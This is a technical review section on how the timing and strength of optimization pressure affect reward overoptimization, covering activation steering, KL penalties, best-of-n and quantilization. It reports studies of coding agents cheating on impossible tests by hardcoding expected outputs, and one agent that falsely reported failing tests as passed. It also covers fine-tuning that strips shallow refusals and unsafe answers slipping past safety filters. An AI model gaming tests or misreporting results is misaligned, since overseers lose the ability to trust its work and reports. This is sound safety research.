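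Early steering can affect later text in two ways. It may change the first tokens the model emits, and the model then continues from those tokens. It also alters the activations at those early positions, which the model draws on through attention when it computes later tokens. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments do not separate these two effects.

The argument starts from prompting. An instruction in a prompt also comes at the beginning of the text, yet it can affect the answer thousands of tokens later. The argument includes a proof that, within a single attention head, changing the activation of one existing token can have exactly the same effect as adding a token to the prompt. The proof requires a condition on the head's weights and holds the other activations fixed, so it doesn't show that steering and prompting are equivalent over a whole generated answer.

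### The schedules and their totals

Constant steering uses the same strength $c_0$ at every token. Prefix steering uses $c_0$ for the first k tokens, counting from the last token of the prompt, and zero after that. Linear decay sets the strength at token t to $c_0(1 - t/K)$ until it reaches zero at token K. Exponential decay multiplies the strength by the same factor at each token and never reaches zero.

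Two schedules can deliver the same total push and spread it very differently. With exponential decay at 0.9 per token, the total is

$$c_0\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = \frac{c_0}{1-0.9} = 10\,c_0,$$

which is also the total for a 10-token prefix at strength $c_0$. But the decaying schedule delivers about a third of its push after the prefix would have ended, and at token 20 it still pushes at 12% of its initial strength.

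| Schedule | Total push | Share within the first 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, 500 tokens | 500 c₀ | 2% |
| Prefix, k = 10 | 10 c₀ | 100% |
| Linear decay, K = 19 | 10 c₀ | 76% |
| Exponential decay, 0.9 per token | 10 c₀ | 65% |
| Exponential decay, 0.992 per token | about 128 c₀ | 8% |

The last row is the exponential schedule that Zhu and Zhu tested. Its strength halves about every 89 tokens, so at the same initial strength it applies roughly 26 times as much total push as their five-token prefix. Their comparison between decay and a short prefix therefore mixes the effect of the total push with the effect of its timing.

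### Prefix steering against constant steering

Zhu and Zhu tested two sizes of Qwen3 (1.7 and 14 billion parameters) and two of OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion). Three of their five tasks concerned the character of a reply: refusing harmful requests, expressing positive sentiment and being polite. In the other two, the model had to solve a competition mathematics problem and then state the final answer either inside a box or in plain text. To check whether steering made the model less capable, they measured its accuracy on the mathematics problems or, for the first three tasks, on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

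Steering only the first one to five tokens often kept much of the control that constant steering achieved, with less loss of accuracy. The formatting tasks are the strongest evidence for early steering, because the model has to reason, sometimes at length, before the steered behavior appears. Refusal is an easier case because the opening words almost entirely determine whether the model refuses.

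Experiments on OLMo 3 7B also compared steering a short prefix with linear decay, exponential decay and two policies that set the steering strength from the model's outputs or from a probe. Steering only the first token generally preserved the most accuracy, while steering the first five gave more control but lost some accuracy. Constant steering and the other policies achieved more control in several settings, but they did not consistently beat short prefixes on both control and accuracy. Someone who needs as much control as possible might still prefer to steer the whole output.

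The comparison may also have understated how well constant steering can work. Zhu and Zhu chose each method's strength from only four values (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10), taking the one that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered accuracy. If constant steering works best at 0.3, for example, this search would miss it. A finer search might narrow the gap, so the result favors short prefixes but does not establish that they beat constant steering at its best strength.

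### Decaying steering on arithmetic problems

The October 2025 study *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* gives exact scores for a strong early push. It steered two Gemma 2 models toward step-by-step reasoning with the schedule

$$c_t = \frac{c_0}{(1+0.5\,t)^{3}}$$

or the same formula with a fourth power. Starting from 400, the cubic version falls to 119 at the next token, 50 at the one after and 26 after that. About 62% of the total push lands on the first token, so this is close to a one-token prefix with a short tail.

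The results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, were:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8% | 22.3% |
| Decaying steering | 16.8% | 49.1% |
| One added word ("Since" for 2B, "to" for 9B) | 16.4% | 48.7% |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.2% | 69.6% |

Steering with a decaying strength more than doubled the accuracy of both models. A constant strength of 600 left the smaller model repeating "Since", and a constant strength of 200 kept some accuracy but still did worse than decay. Slowing the decay by replacing the third power with the first or second also lowered accuracy.

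But adding a single word to the prompt worked about as well. For the larger model, the word "First" did better than steering, at 53.9%. The benefit seems to come mostly from getting the model to begin a worked solution, which it then continues. This fits the idea that early tokens shape the rest of the output, but it leaves little reason to use activation steering instead of adding a word to the prompt.

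The study kept the steering strength constant for behaviors that have to hold at every token. With constant steering, a Gemma 2 model wrote entirely in capitals in 81.6% of cases, compared with 70.1% with a direct instruction.

### Does position matter, or only the total?

To test whether the first tokens are special, one can compare steering them with steering the same number of tokens at random positions. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B in *A Coin Flip Per Token*. One method flips a weighted coin at each token to decide whether to steer it. The other flips one coin for the whole output and, if it comes up heads, steers the first 32 or 64 tokens. The tasks were to make continuations less toxic and to make them express fear or sadness.

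In Llama, steering a random half of the tokens achieved more than 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering every token. For emotions, about 70% of tokens had to be steered to achieve three quarters of the full effect. In the Gemma toxicity experiment, repetition and perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the text is under another model) both rose as the share of steered tokens grew.

When Eshraghi and colleagues matched the share of tokens actually steered, neither early steering nor steering at random positions consistently did better. At the same coin probability, random steering usually had the larger effect, but it also steered more tokens.

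Even that comparison is unfair to early steering, because a single coin flip decides whether each output is steered at all. At a probability of one half, half the outputs are not steered, which dilutes the average. The table below corrects for this using Gemma's results. For the two early-steering rows, it takes the runs in which 90% of outputs were steered and divides their results by 0.9.

| Tokens steered | Toxicity reduction | Gain in fear probability |
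|---|---|---|
| Random 29% | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| First 32 (about 30%) | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Random 49% | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| First 64 (about 59%) | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Random 71% | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Random 87% | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Steering the first 32 tokens reduces toxicity about as much as steering 87% of tokens at random. For fear, steering the first 32 tokens achieves less than a third of the effect, and steering more tokens keeps increasing it. The original measurements vary by about 0.02 to 0.04, so small differences between neighboring rows mean little, but the contrast between the two tasks is large. Early steering seems to be enough to keep a continuation civil, while sustained fear seems to depend more on the total amount of steering.

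Zhu and Zhu's mathematics suggests why a plain total is the wrong thing to count. An attention head averages information from earlier tokens, giving token i a weight $a_i$. Pushing every token in a set S with strength λ (here a steering strength, not a reward multiplier) shifts that average in proportion to $\lambda\sum_{i\in S} a_i$. Pushing only token j with strength b shifts it in proportion to $b\,a_j$. Ignoring any change in the weights themselves, the two are equal when

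$$b = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S} a_i}{a_j}.$$

If ten tokens receive equal attention, a push on one of them must be ten times as strong to match a push on all ten. If that token receives half of the attention going to the ten, the push needs to be only twice as strong. On 100 harmful requests, the single-token strength calculated this way best reproduced the attention output of a weak push on 128 tokens. A token's importance therefore depends on how much later tokens attend to it, and early tokens often receive a lot of attention.

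Researchers do not agree on whether to steer early. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) steers only the last 20% of the token sequence, with the strength rising linearly from half to full. Its tasks end in a choice, such as whether to gamble or accept an offer, so steering close to the decision makes sense.

### The theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyze what happens to the next token as the push gets stronger. They use a simplified model that has learned the token probabilities in its training data perfectly. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z in contexts that show the target concept, minus its average in the contrasting contexts. Under their assumptions, steering with strength α gives

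$$p_\alpha(z) \;\propto\; p_0(z)\,\exp\big(\alpha\,M(z)\big).$$

This has the same form as the reward-tilted distribution, with M as the reward and α as the reward strength. As α grows, the log-probability of a token z changes at a rate of M(z) minus the current average of M. That average rises with α, so a token gains probability until the average exceeds its M, then loses probability to tokens with higher M. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining. The good answer in the earlier three-answer example gained and then lost probability in the same way.

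Taimeskhanov and colleagues found this rise and fall in eleven language models, with concepts such as joy and evil. They also proved that, in the simplified model, even a small push worsens its predictions on ordinary text, and that the damage initially grows with the square of the push's strength.

If damage grows with the square of the push, that counts against steering only the early tokens. Suppose the damage at different tokens simply added up. A push of 1 on each of ten tokens would then do 10 units of damage, while a push of 10 on a single token would do 100, so spreading out a fixed total push would do less damage. A short, strong push at the start makes sense only if early tokens have enough extra influence to justify the damage, or if the damage stops growing as the push gets stronger.

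Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as steering gets very strong, a model's next-token probabilities approach a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the prompt. This limits the direct damage from steering a single token. But if every token is steered that strongly, the model draws each one from nearly the same distribution, which probably explains the repeated "Since".

### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

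If the first tokens matter most, a developer may want to shield them from optimization pressure. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's replies, so further fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals by altering very little. As a defense, they add a constraint at each token position that discourages the fine-tuned model from departing from the original, with the strongest constraints on the first few tokens. In their experiments, this preserved refusals much better than ordinary fine-tuning.

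Prefix steering and this defense both assume that the start of an output strongly influences the rest. Prefix steering applies the most pressure there because the designer trusts the direction of the push, while the defense allows the least change there because the fine-tuning data may be harmful. The defense may be the better approach to follow when a proxy reward is flawed, since an early push in the wrong direction would also steer the rest of the output. However, Qi and colleagues designed the constraint to protect refusals, and a model that still refuses dangerous requests could learn to exploit a test suite later in its answers.

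Later work suggests that the case for steering only the start of an output is stronger for safety than for other goals. Eshraghi and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Hu and colleagues that uses a learned estimate of reward to steer selected tokens. When the method steered only a few tokens, choosing them by position was competitive on safety tasks but did worse on helpfulness. A helpful answer has to stay accurate and relevant to the end, so its opening determines less of its quality.

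### Why diffusion models and language models can need opposite schedules

The case for steering a language model early is that early steps can have a large effect on the finished output. The reward can be hard to predict at that stage, which is the argument for keeping early guidance weak in diffusion models. Steering doesn't require such a prediction, because the steering direction is fixed before generation begins.

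Some properties of text can also be predicted very early. Suppose a model begins half its replies to a certain request with "Sorry" and half with "Sure", and refuses in 98% of the "Sorry" replies and 5% of the "Sure" replies. With these invented numbers, the first word explains about 87% of the variance in whether the model refuses. In the simple diffusion example, the state a tenth of the way through explained only 1% of the variance in the output.

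Text methods that rely on a reward model face the same difficulty as diffusion guidance, because the first word of a long proof reveals little about whether the proof is correct. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes two kinds of reward-guided decoding. Some methods consult the reward at every token, and others score a whole reasoning step or segment before continuing. If the reward concerns the finished answer, an early score is a prediction, and steering strongly on a poor prediction could commit the model to a bad opening that it cannot revise.

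Diffusion models also commit early to parts of their output, which is why Oh and colleagues' search for promising starting noise improved layouts. Early pressure can help in either kind of model if the designer knows which direction to steer it.

### How far a short push can amplify an exploit

Stopping steering early should limit exploitation. Suppose that once steering stops, the model continues from the opening exactly as the base model would. If steering makes no opening more than m times as likely as before, it cannot make any complete answer more than m times as likely. An exploit that appears in 0.1% of the base model's answers could reach at most 2% when m is 20.

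Steering that continues throughout the output has no such early limit. If it makes each successive token of an exploit 5% more likely, an exploit 100 tokens long becomes about 130 times as likely. Steering only a short prefix therefore has an advantage when dangerous outputs are rare and take many tokens to carry out.

The protection weakens quickly in other cases. Strong steering can make a rare opening thousands of times as likely, which raises m. Some exploits, such as wordiness, are already common, so even a small increase would matter. The model can also still attend to the altered activations after steering stops, so it may not continue exactly as the base model would.

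### Steering experiments that measure exploitation

Most of the evidence so far concerns refusals, tone, formatting and arithmetic, so it applies to reward exploitation only by analogy. A few recent studies measure exploitation directly, but they mostly steer the model away from cheating rather than toward a score.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks with deliberately wrong tests that an agent can pass only by cheating, for example by writing the expected outputs directly into its code. They steered Qwen3.5-27B at every reasoning token and ran each setting 60 times. Without steering, the model cheated in 27% of runs and solved 75% of the ordinary versions of the tasks. With the best constant setting, it cheated in 0% of runs and solved 82% of the ordinary versions.

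That result is evidence against the claim that constant steering keeps harming reasoning. The original runs used to find the steering directions averaged about 80,000 tokens, far longer than the outputs in the prefix-steering experiments, yet constant steering on the same kind of task did no visible damage. The rise from 75% to 82% is within the margin of error, but a large loss would have been visible. Choosing a good direction may matter more than steering only at the start of the output.

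On 309 non-coding prompts, the strongest constant steering reduced exploitation from 42% to 6%, but the share of degenerate answers rose from 4% to 11%. In single replies like these, steering only the opening tokens might have kept the benefit with fewer degenerate answers, but Meek and colleagues did not test a prefix or a decaying schedule. They compared constant steering with methods that act only when an activation crosses a threshold.

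In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) show how much the strength of constant steering can matter. They built a steering direction from stories about everyday tasks going badly, with no examples of cheating, and subtracted it from the activations of Qwen3.6-27B during an impossible coding task. The strengths below are fractions of the size of the model's activations.

| Strength subtracted | Runs with cheating |
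|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 0.125 | 83% |
| 0.25 | 39% |
| 0.375 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0% |

The zero cheating rate in the last row is misleading. In 13 of 20 runs at that strength, the agent repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed, even right after a message that they had failed. Among runs without cheating, the share of replies that pointed out the contradictory tests after a rejection fell from 99% at strength 0.25 to 10% at 0.5. The agent stopped cheating because it no longer recognized its failures. Anyone who tests a schedule on the cheating rate alone could mistake this for an improvement.

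Two other studies compare continuous steering with steering that a monitor switches on. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) eliminated detected cheating on 64 coding problems by steering only when a monitor's score was high. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) compares always-on steering with a version that uses a threshold, measuring both exploitation and task success. Neither study isolates the effect of steering only the opening tokens.

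For an agent, "the start" could mean the start of the whole run or the start of each turn. Steering only the first five tokens of an 80,000-token run would cover less than 0.01% of it. Steering the first five tokens of each of 120 turns would cover 600 tokens, still under 1%, and would reapply the steering after every new tool result. The second version looks more promising, because the moderate steering in Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' experiment worked by keeping the agent trying honest fixes for longer, and an agent has to decide whether to keep trying them after each failed test.

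## The case that total pressure matters and that stopping early is enough

Schedules that start weak and schedules that start strong are both based on the assumption that the timing of the pressure changes the result. A simpler view is that, regardless of timing, the true reward rises and then falls along a fixed curve as a model moves away from its base, and a schedule only determines where on that curve the model ends up. A lower constant pressure or an earlier stop would then reach the same point.

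### The 2022 overoptimization curves

The best-known support for this view comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Tracking the true reward over whole runs would have taken far too many human ratings, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score throughout.

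Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and this β is not the KL coefficient. The α term describes the early gains, and the β term describes how the proxy's errors come to outweigh them. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000.

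Both curves are fairly flat near the top. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The share of the peak gain that a model keeps then depends only on how its final KL divergence compares with the best one:

| Final KL divergence, relative to the best | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
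| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

If the formulas hold, a developer who stops anywhere between half and double the best KL divergence keeps at least 83% of the possible gain, so the timing need not be precise. There is less room for error when the developer decides when to stop by counting training steps, because the divergence in these runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Training for twice the best number of steps therefore quadruples the divergence and loses 39% of the gain.

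### The KL penalty as a form of early stopping

Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In one set of experiments, Gao and colleagues added penalties of several sizes and found that the gold score still depended only on how far the model had diverged from its starting point. A penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping earlier would have. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy reward but not the gold score, so the gap between them widened.

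This is the central result for the view that only total pressure matters, but the experiment did not test a schedule, because each run kept its penalty constant. It also used only one size of language model and one size of reward model. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training procedure. Their training algorithm, PPO, separately limits how far the model moves in each update, and this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they could not explain why. If that difference is real, how a procedure restrains the model matters as well as how far the model finally moves.

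*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats stopping at a KL threshold as implicit KL regularization, which fits the result. But it adds that a penalized model with a higher proxy reward must have learned a different policy. Two models with the same gold score on one set of prompts could therefore behave differently on others.

The curve also differs between methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, and it peaked at a higher gold score. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods, so "total pressure" is well defined only within a single method. A model can drift in ways that raise the divergence without changing the proxy or gold score, and a small, targeted change can alter its behavior a great deal.

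### Later tests of the curve

Later experiments have reproduced the rise and fall. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found it with openly available models after flipping 25% of the preference labels to imitate the disagreement common among human raters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports the same pattern for another family of models trained with PPO.

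Overoptimization also appears in direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods, which train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarize posts, with seven settings of the KL coefficient, and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a loose constraint often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results, but the quadratic in d that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than any particular equation for it.

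Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best stopping point depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further movement cannot be relied on to bring any gain. Doubling the data therefore justifies an increase of only about 0.7 in the allowed divergence.

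They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. As predicted, the peak gold score grew with √(log M), and R² was at least 0.95 in nearly every setting. The tests used best-of-n and an approximation of the reward-tilted distribution made by reweighting sampled answers. Neither method trains a language model against the proxy, so the tests could not have detected an effect of timing during training.

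Even a constant KL coefficient needs retuning when the reward model changes. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that lowering the coefficient, which increases optimization pressure, badly hurt overall performance with a 13-billion-parameter reward model but improved it with a 70-billion-parameter one.

### What moves the curve

If stopping early only selects a point on the curve, improving the curve itself requires some other change, and the clearest improvements have come from changing the reward. Coste and colleagues trained five copies of a proxy from different random starts and used the lowest of their five scores, so an answer needed a high score from every copy to earn a high reward. Eliminating overoptimization with one proxy took a KL coefficient of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance, while a coefficient of 0.01 was enough with the five copies and did not noticeably reduce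 performance. Relying only on a stronger KL penalty would have avoided the decline but given up achievable gains.

Fresh feedback should help for a similar reason. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, and training a new reward model for each, adds βd·log k to the final gold score. They assume, without testing it, that the fitted constants stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up.

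Other results suggest that how the model is updated matters even when the reward stays the same. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), ordinary training raised the proxy reward to about 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two. Restricting the updates to a few directions in line with a clean training run delayed the exploitation and preserved more of the true reward. With the tightest restriction, the proxy reward had still not reached 0.9 after 400 steps. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would also have kept the true reward at 0.505, but the decline is much steeper than the 2022 curves suggest, so stopping late loses more of the true reward.

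The order of training can matter too. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied models that learn to write code and often end up cheating. They built a simulator that learns from a few smaller training runs and predicts when cheating will become dominant in a new one. They used it to find orderings of the same training scenarios that let models train 96.6% longer before cheating became dominant. Reordering scenarios is not a pressure schedule, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only total pressure matters. They also found that the onset of dominant cheating varied substantially between training recipes and even between repeated runs of one recipe, so a fixed number of steps is a poor stopping rule.

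The most direct evidence against this view is a test in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where a KL coefficient that shrank during training worked better than a fixed one.

### A stopping rule from geometry

Gao and colleagues described the downturn but did not derive it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why it happens in a simpler setting and uses that explanation to derive a rule for when to stop.

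Suppose an agent moves among a finite number of states and picks an action in each. Its policy determines how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a many-dimensional space, and the points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A reward assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and the expected reward is the sum of each frequency times its number. Every reward therefore has one direction in which it rises fastest. The angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards disagree, and at 0° they rank all policies identically.

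Suppose the proxy and true rewards are unit vectors 60° apart. While the agent's policy is inside the polytope, training can move it straight along the proxy's direction. Each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy reward and cos 60° = 0.5 to the true reward. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can only slide along it. If it slides at 45° to the proxy's direction, the proxy reward still rises by cos 45° = 0.71 per unit. The effect on the true reward depends on the face's orientation. If the slide turns toward the true reward's direction, the true reward rises by cos 15° = 0.97 per unit, and if it turns away, the true reward falls by 0.26 per unit.

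Someone who sees only the proxy cannot tell these cases apart. A slide at angle φ to the proxy's direction could lower the true reward whenever φ + θ is more than 90°, which is the same as saying that cos φ is less than sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} \;<\; \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert ,$$

where the last factor is the length of the proxy reward's direction vector (1 in the example). At 60° the threshold is 0.87, so training stops at the face. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, if the proxy gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking along the path, this stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any point on it.

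The experiments used small simulated problems, including grid worlds, random environments with up to 512 states and branching trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The early-stopping rule prevented the downturn every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The other four fifths of the experiments had no downturn, so stopping early could only lose reward or leave it unchanged.

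Each point on the path in these experiments was a separate solution produced by a constant amount of pressure, so stopping early meant choosing a lower constant. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a well-chosen constant can avoid the downturn, but the experiments did not test whether a schedule could lose less.

### What a bound on the angle demands

The guarantee requires an upper bound on θ. If the true angle exceeds the bound, the result can be as bad as optimizing without a stopping rule. A cautious bound gives up a lot of optimization, because the threshold rises quickly with the angle, from 0.17 at 10° to 0.50 at 30° and 0.87 at 60°. At 90° the rule permits no optimization.

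Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgments of the true reward. Either would be difficult for a language model, whose states are all the texts it might have written so far. The stopping rule can also forbid useful optimization when exploits are rare. The three-answer example from the start has proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 5 and true rewards of 0, 2 and −5. After subtracting the average from each set, which does not change how either set ranks policies, the angle between them is about 140°, so the rule would not allow the first step. Yet tilting that model with a reward strength of 0.75 more than doubled its expected true reward.

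The two analyses differ because the angle gives the exploit as much weight as the ordinary answer, even though the base model produces the exploit only once in a thousand attempts. KL-based methods start from the base model's probabilities, so a rare exploit stays rare for a while, and the model can improve safely during that time. To use that time, a developer has to know roughly how rare the exploits are and how much the proxy overrates them. The angle would be small enough to permit useful optimization only if the proxy were nearly right even about answers no one has seen.

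### Best-of-n as a measure of pressure

Best-of-n has no training run to stop, and its only setting is the number of outputs drawn. Researchers usually convert n into a KL divergence with the formula

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For n = 16, this gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.83. For n = 60,000, which Gao and colleagues used in their largest experiment, it gives about 10. Because the divergence grows slowly with n, best-of-n needs an enormous number of samples to apply as much pressure as a long training run.

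*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, best-of-n can at most make the better one certain, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69, however large n becomes. The formula is close when each output is so improbable that the n samples almost never repeat. That usually holds for long answers but not for a choice among a few options.

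In the three-answer example, best-of-n returns the exploit if it appears among the n samples, and otherwise returns the good answer if that appears. Best-of-n therefore becomes more likely to return the exploit as n grows.

| n | KL by the formula | Actual KL | P(exploit) | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.004 | 0.66 |
| 33 | 2.53 | 2.11 | 0.032 | 1.71 |
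| 300 | 4.71 | 2.93 | 0.259 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.56 | 0.632 | −2.43 |

With best-of-n, the true reward again rises and then falls, but its peak of 1.71 is far above the 0.49 that the reward-tilted distribution reached. Tilting responds to the size of the score, and the exploit scores much higher than the good answer. Best-of-n uses only the ranking and can never make an output more than n times as likely as before. In this example, the selection method matters more than tuning its strength. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak than best-of-n.

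The quantilizer, an early theoretical design by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), limits how much more likely any action can become. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a safer alternative to an agent that maximizes its objective. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probability under the base distribution. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. *when to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, recounts Taylor's proof that no other method earns a higher proxy reward under the same cap.

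With q = 0.1, a quantilizer would do very well in the three-answer example, choosing the exploit only 1% of the time and achieving an expected true reward of 1.93. With q = 0.001, it would always choose the exploit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that lowering q appears to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The cap limits the damage for a given q but does not determine which q is safe.

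### Choosing the selection strength with HedgeTune

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a way to choose the setting. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. It replaces each proxy score with its percentile u, between 0 and 1, and then finds the n at which a further increase would stop raising the expected true reward:

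$$\int_0^1 r_{\text{true}}(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{\,n-1}\,du = 0.$$

The condition is easier to interpret for soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and then picks one at random, with an adjustable preference for high proxy scores. When the proxy is useful and this preference is weak, outputs with higher proxy scores also tend to have higher true rewards. HedgeTune strengthens the preference until this correlation disappears among the selected outputs. Beyond that point, selecting harder on the proxy lowers the true reward.

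The expected true reward can have more than one turning point as selection gets stronger, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one, whatever the true reward is. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Under best-of-n, the expected true reward rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, drops to about 0.05 near n = 45, and then climbs toward 1. It has a single peak if the true reward rises and then falls only once as the proxy percentile increases. This is a reasonable assumption for a proxy that fails only at the top, but a developer would have to check it.

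In a controlled test, the researchers made the proxy misleading for the top 5% of 60,000 responses to one prompt. Soft best-of-n with the tuned strength achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. The researchers also trained proxies on noisy preference labels, following Coste and colleagues' setup, with 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts. Tuning held the true reward near its peak in cases where it rose and then fell. When the proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting ignored it and used the base model.

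These are good results for a constant setting, but HedgeTune needs true rewards for a one-time calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using an AI judge or a stronger reward model where human ratings are too expensive, but the result is then only as reliable as that substitute. The sample also has to contain the exploits. If it misses a rare one, as a small spot check usually would, the data won't show that a very large n is harmful. Whether a developer can find the stopping point without any true rewards is a separate and harder question.

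### When a safety filter comes before best-of-n

Many systems first discard answers that a safety model rejects and then choose the highest-scoring answer that remains. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study how this can fail. The filter lets through a few unsafe answers, and the selection step may then favor them.

They prove that if the unsafe answers that pass the filter are more likely than the safe ones to earn extreme scores, the chance of selecting an unsafe answer approaches 100% as the number of samples, n, grows. This can happen even when the filter is nearly always right. For example, suppose 1% of all samples are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer can. The system then returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% of the time with 500.

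In one simulation, 39% of answers were safe, 1% were unsafe but passed the filter, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The unsafe answers' scores were five times as noisy as those of the safe answers. As n increased from 1 to 8,192, the share of unsafe selections rose from 2.3% to 99.96%, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20.

The effect was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B for each of several hundred harmful prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and used a separate classifier to decide which answers were really unsafe. With the Beaver reward model, unsafe selections rose from 9.1% at n = 1 to 13.4% at n = 256. When they ranked the same answers with the Skywork reward model, the rate fell to 6.8%.

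They traced the difference to the ranking. At n = 256, neither system had a safe answer available in 1.6% of cases. An unsafe answer outscored every safe one in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. More selection pressure therefore made one system less safe and the other safer, even though both used the same filter and candidate answers.

Wachi and colleagues also tested a gentler selection method that limits how much it can favor a few answers. Its risk has an upper bound that does not grow with n, and with Beaver its rate of unsafe answers stayed closer to that of random selection among the answers that passed. With Skywork it selected unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, more often than full-strength best-of-n. Weaker selection helps when the reward model ranks exploits too highly, but it loses some of the protection that a good ranking provides. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024)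 identifies a worse case for any kind of restraint, where the proxy's errors are so extreme that even a KL penalty does not prevent exploitation.

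## The case for adjusting pressure to measurements during the run

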